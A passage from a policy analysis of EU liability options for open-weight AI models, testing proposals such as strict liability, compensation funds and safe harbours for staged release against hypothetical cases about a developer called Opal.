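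A more limited presumption could apply once investigators had found good evidence of which model the attackers used. Opal would then have to show that its carelessness made no difference, much as the Dutch Supreme Court expected of the police in the shooting case. The hospital's claim would still fail on the current facts, but a victim with better evidence would no longer have to show what the criminals would otherwise have done.

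### Narrowing the open-source exclusion

While legislators were still negotiating the Product Liability Directive, Fernandez objected to its exclusion for non-commercial open-source software. She wanted the AI Liability Directive to cover all open-source AI, commercial or not. She argued that nobody had clearly defined open source for AI, so companies could use the label to escape liability. She also pointed out that other people can remove the safeguards from a university's model just as they can from a company's.

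Ending the exclusion entirely would put volunteers and researchers at risk of financial ruin over software they give away. Few could insure themselves, and many would stop publishing their models or keep them inside the university, which would remove some of the best material for independent safety research.

Legislators could end the exclusion only for models in the AI Act's systemic-risk tier. This would affect very few volunteers, since training a model of that size costs millions of euros. It would also align the directive with the AI Act's open-source exemptions.

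Either change would help only some of the victims. The triage patient would gain a claim against Opal even if Opal were non-commercial, which matters if the start-up goes bankrupt. The hospital still couldn't claim, since the directive protects only individuals. The patient injured in the attack and the woman in the pictures would still have to persuade a court that strangers' ability to retrain a model makes it defective.

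### Liability for modifiers and hosts

Fernandez also proposes joint liability for everyone who develops or deploys a general-purpose system that causes damage. The victim could claim the full amount from any of them, and they would divide the cost afterwards, partly according to what each knew about the danger. She proposes this because large developers often push the risk onto smaller customers. She compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in 2023, and all five excluded liability for most kinds of damage. Four capped any remaining liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid.

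Bertolini thinks that if nobody can tell whether the model, the app or a human decision caused an injury, making all the companies jointly liable only moves the dispute into a second lawsuit between them. He would rather the law name one responsible party in advance and let it recover money from the others.

Open release sharpens this dispute because some parties are anonymous. If a court awarded the woman in the intimate-images case €100,000 against Opal and the hobbyist together, Opal would have to pay all of it, then try to recover a share from someone known only by a pseudonym. That's good for the victim, but it makes Opal responsible for a change it didn't make and couldn't prevent, unless Opal had released an image model that was unusually easy to misuse.

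A hosting site is easier to find. The law could make a repository liable if it kept offering a model after a credible report that people were using it to make sexual images of real women. Hosts already have a duty to act on reports of illegal content, and this rule would extend it to weights that contain no illegal images themselves. Sites might delete lawful models whenever somebody complained, and the worst models would probably move to sites outside the EU, where fewer people would come across them.

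For the hospital, sharing liability with modifiers is useless. The modifiers are the criminals.

### Insurance and compensation funds

A large damages award does little if the developer can't pay it. Suppose the €200 million of expected harm in the earlier example is a one-in-five chance of €1 billion in damage, and Opal has only €70 million, including its earnings from the release. If the damage occurs, Opal goes bankrupt and the victims go uncompensated for the other €930 million. Opal's expected payment is only €14 million, so even strict liability won't stop it from publishing a harmful model.

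Compulsory insurance is meant to prevent this. The 2020 resolution would have required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance up to the resolution's compensation limits. An insurer would test the model before setting a price, and might refuse to cover a release that looked too dangerous. But if Opal had to buy full cover, the premium would be at least €200 million, and Opal would have to give up both the useful release and the harmful one. With cover limited to a few million euros, it could publish both.

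Insurers may also be unable to price the risk. ECIPE's *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, argues that the risk of general-purpose software often cannot be estimated reliably because it depends on each use. It describes similar difficulties with software used alongside open-source code. Open-weight models combine both problems, and insurers have little past data on rare but very expensive accidents. Under the withdrawn directive, the Commission would not have reviewed the case for strict liability and compulsory insurance until five years after the deadline for national laws.

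A compensation fund would pay victims directly. EU countries already have bodies that compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar fund for AI could pay the patient in the ransomware case even if no one knew whose model the attackers used. It could also pay the triage patient if the start-up and the developer were both bankrupt.

The money could come from a levy on AI companies, from taxpayers or from both. A levy of €20 million on each large release would still leave Opal with €30 million in both of the earlier examples, so it would publish either model. To influence developers, the levy would have to rise with the danger of the release, which somebody would have to measure. The levy would be difficult to collect from a foreign company that gives its weights away. The fund could charge cloud companies and other businesses that run the models in the EU, but they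 would be paying for harm from private copies they did not run.

The fund would also need a rule for which victims it covers. If it covered only attacks that used AI, investigators might be unable to tell which attacks qualified. It would also treat patients with the same injury differently depending on whether a language model wrote the ransomware, though they would deserve the same help. A fund for all victims of serious cyberattacks would avoid both problems, but it would cost more and have less to do with AI developers.

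### A safe harbour for staged release

Most of these proposals would expose developers to extra costs. A safe harbour would instead protect them from some lawsuits if they release their models carefully. For example, Opal might first offer its model only through its own service, then give vetted security teams a copy they could retrain. If nobody found a serious danger within an agreed period, Opal could publish the weights. A court would then not treat the release as careless unless Opal had hidden or ignored evidence.

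Z.AI already released its GLM-5.3 model in roughly this way, and DeepSeek's new policy allows for phased releases. Legal protection would give other developers a reason to do the same. In the example above, Opal would spend €10 million on precautions and keep €40 million, so the useful release would go ahead. The harmful release would also go ahead, unless the conditions included a limit on danger that applied even to well-tested models.

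The Future of Life Institute would consider a much narrower exemption, limited to purely academic researchers who protect a model's weights, accept outside audits and don't pass the model on to third parties (summarised in Fernandez, 2023, *FLI AI Liability Directive*). The exemption would therefore protect research on a model but not its open release.

Victims would bear the losses when the tests missed something. The early stages could also be falsely reassuring, because users of a hosted model can't retrain its weights, and a criminal can wait until the weights can be downloaded. Legislators could reduce victims' losses by limiting the safe harbour to negligence claims, so that someone injured by a defective model kept their product liability claim. They could also combine the safe harbour with a fund.

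### The options tested against the three cases

The table shows what each option would add to existing law in the Opal version of each case. "Strict liability for developers" is Fernandez's approach, and "strict liability for operators" is the approach of both Bertolini and Parliament's 2020 resolution.

| Option | Heart attack after wrong advice | Ransomware attack on the hospital | Sexual images of a former colleague | Developer abroad or unable to pay |
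|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive, as proposed | Might help against the start-up, but hardly against Opal | Almost no help | Almost no help | No help |
| Strict liability for developers | The patient no longer has to prove a defect | Helps only if the victims can prove the attackers used Opal's model | Helps if the rule covers versions that strangers have retrained | The victim may win and still not be paid |
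| Strict liability for operators | Easier claim against the start-up, once its app counts as high-risk | No help, because the criminals operate the copy | No help against Opal | Helps if the operator is in the EU and has money |
| Duty of care with set tests | Helps if the required tests would have found the fault | Helps if Opal skipped the tests and the victims can identify the model | Helps if the tests include retraining an image model | May influence developers that want EU customers |
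| Reversed burden on fault | Opal has to prove it took care | The same, but the victims still have to identify the model | Opal has to prove it took care | No help with collecting the money |
| Narrower open-source exclusion | Helps if Opal's release was non-commercial | Little help | Little help | No help |
| Liability shared with modifiers and hosts | Adds little, because the start-up is already liable | No help, because the criminals made the changes | Helps if the repository ignored a report | Helps if another liable party is in the EU |
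| Compulsory insurance | Pays if an insured company is liable | Pays only if the victims can prove a claim against Opal | Unlikely to cover an anonymous hobbyist | Helps if a bankrupt developer was insured, but a foreign one may never buy cover |
| Compensation fund | Pays if the companies can't | Can pay the patient without identifying the model | Can pay for her depression and lost income, if the fund covers them | Pays either way |
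| Safe harbour for staged release | Weakens a negligence claim against Opal | Weakens a negligence claim, but may prevent some attacks | Weakens a negligence claim, but may lead to better safeguards | Pays nobody, and may not attract developers that courts can't reach |
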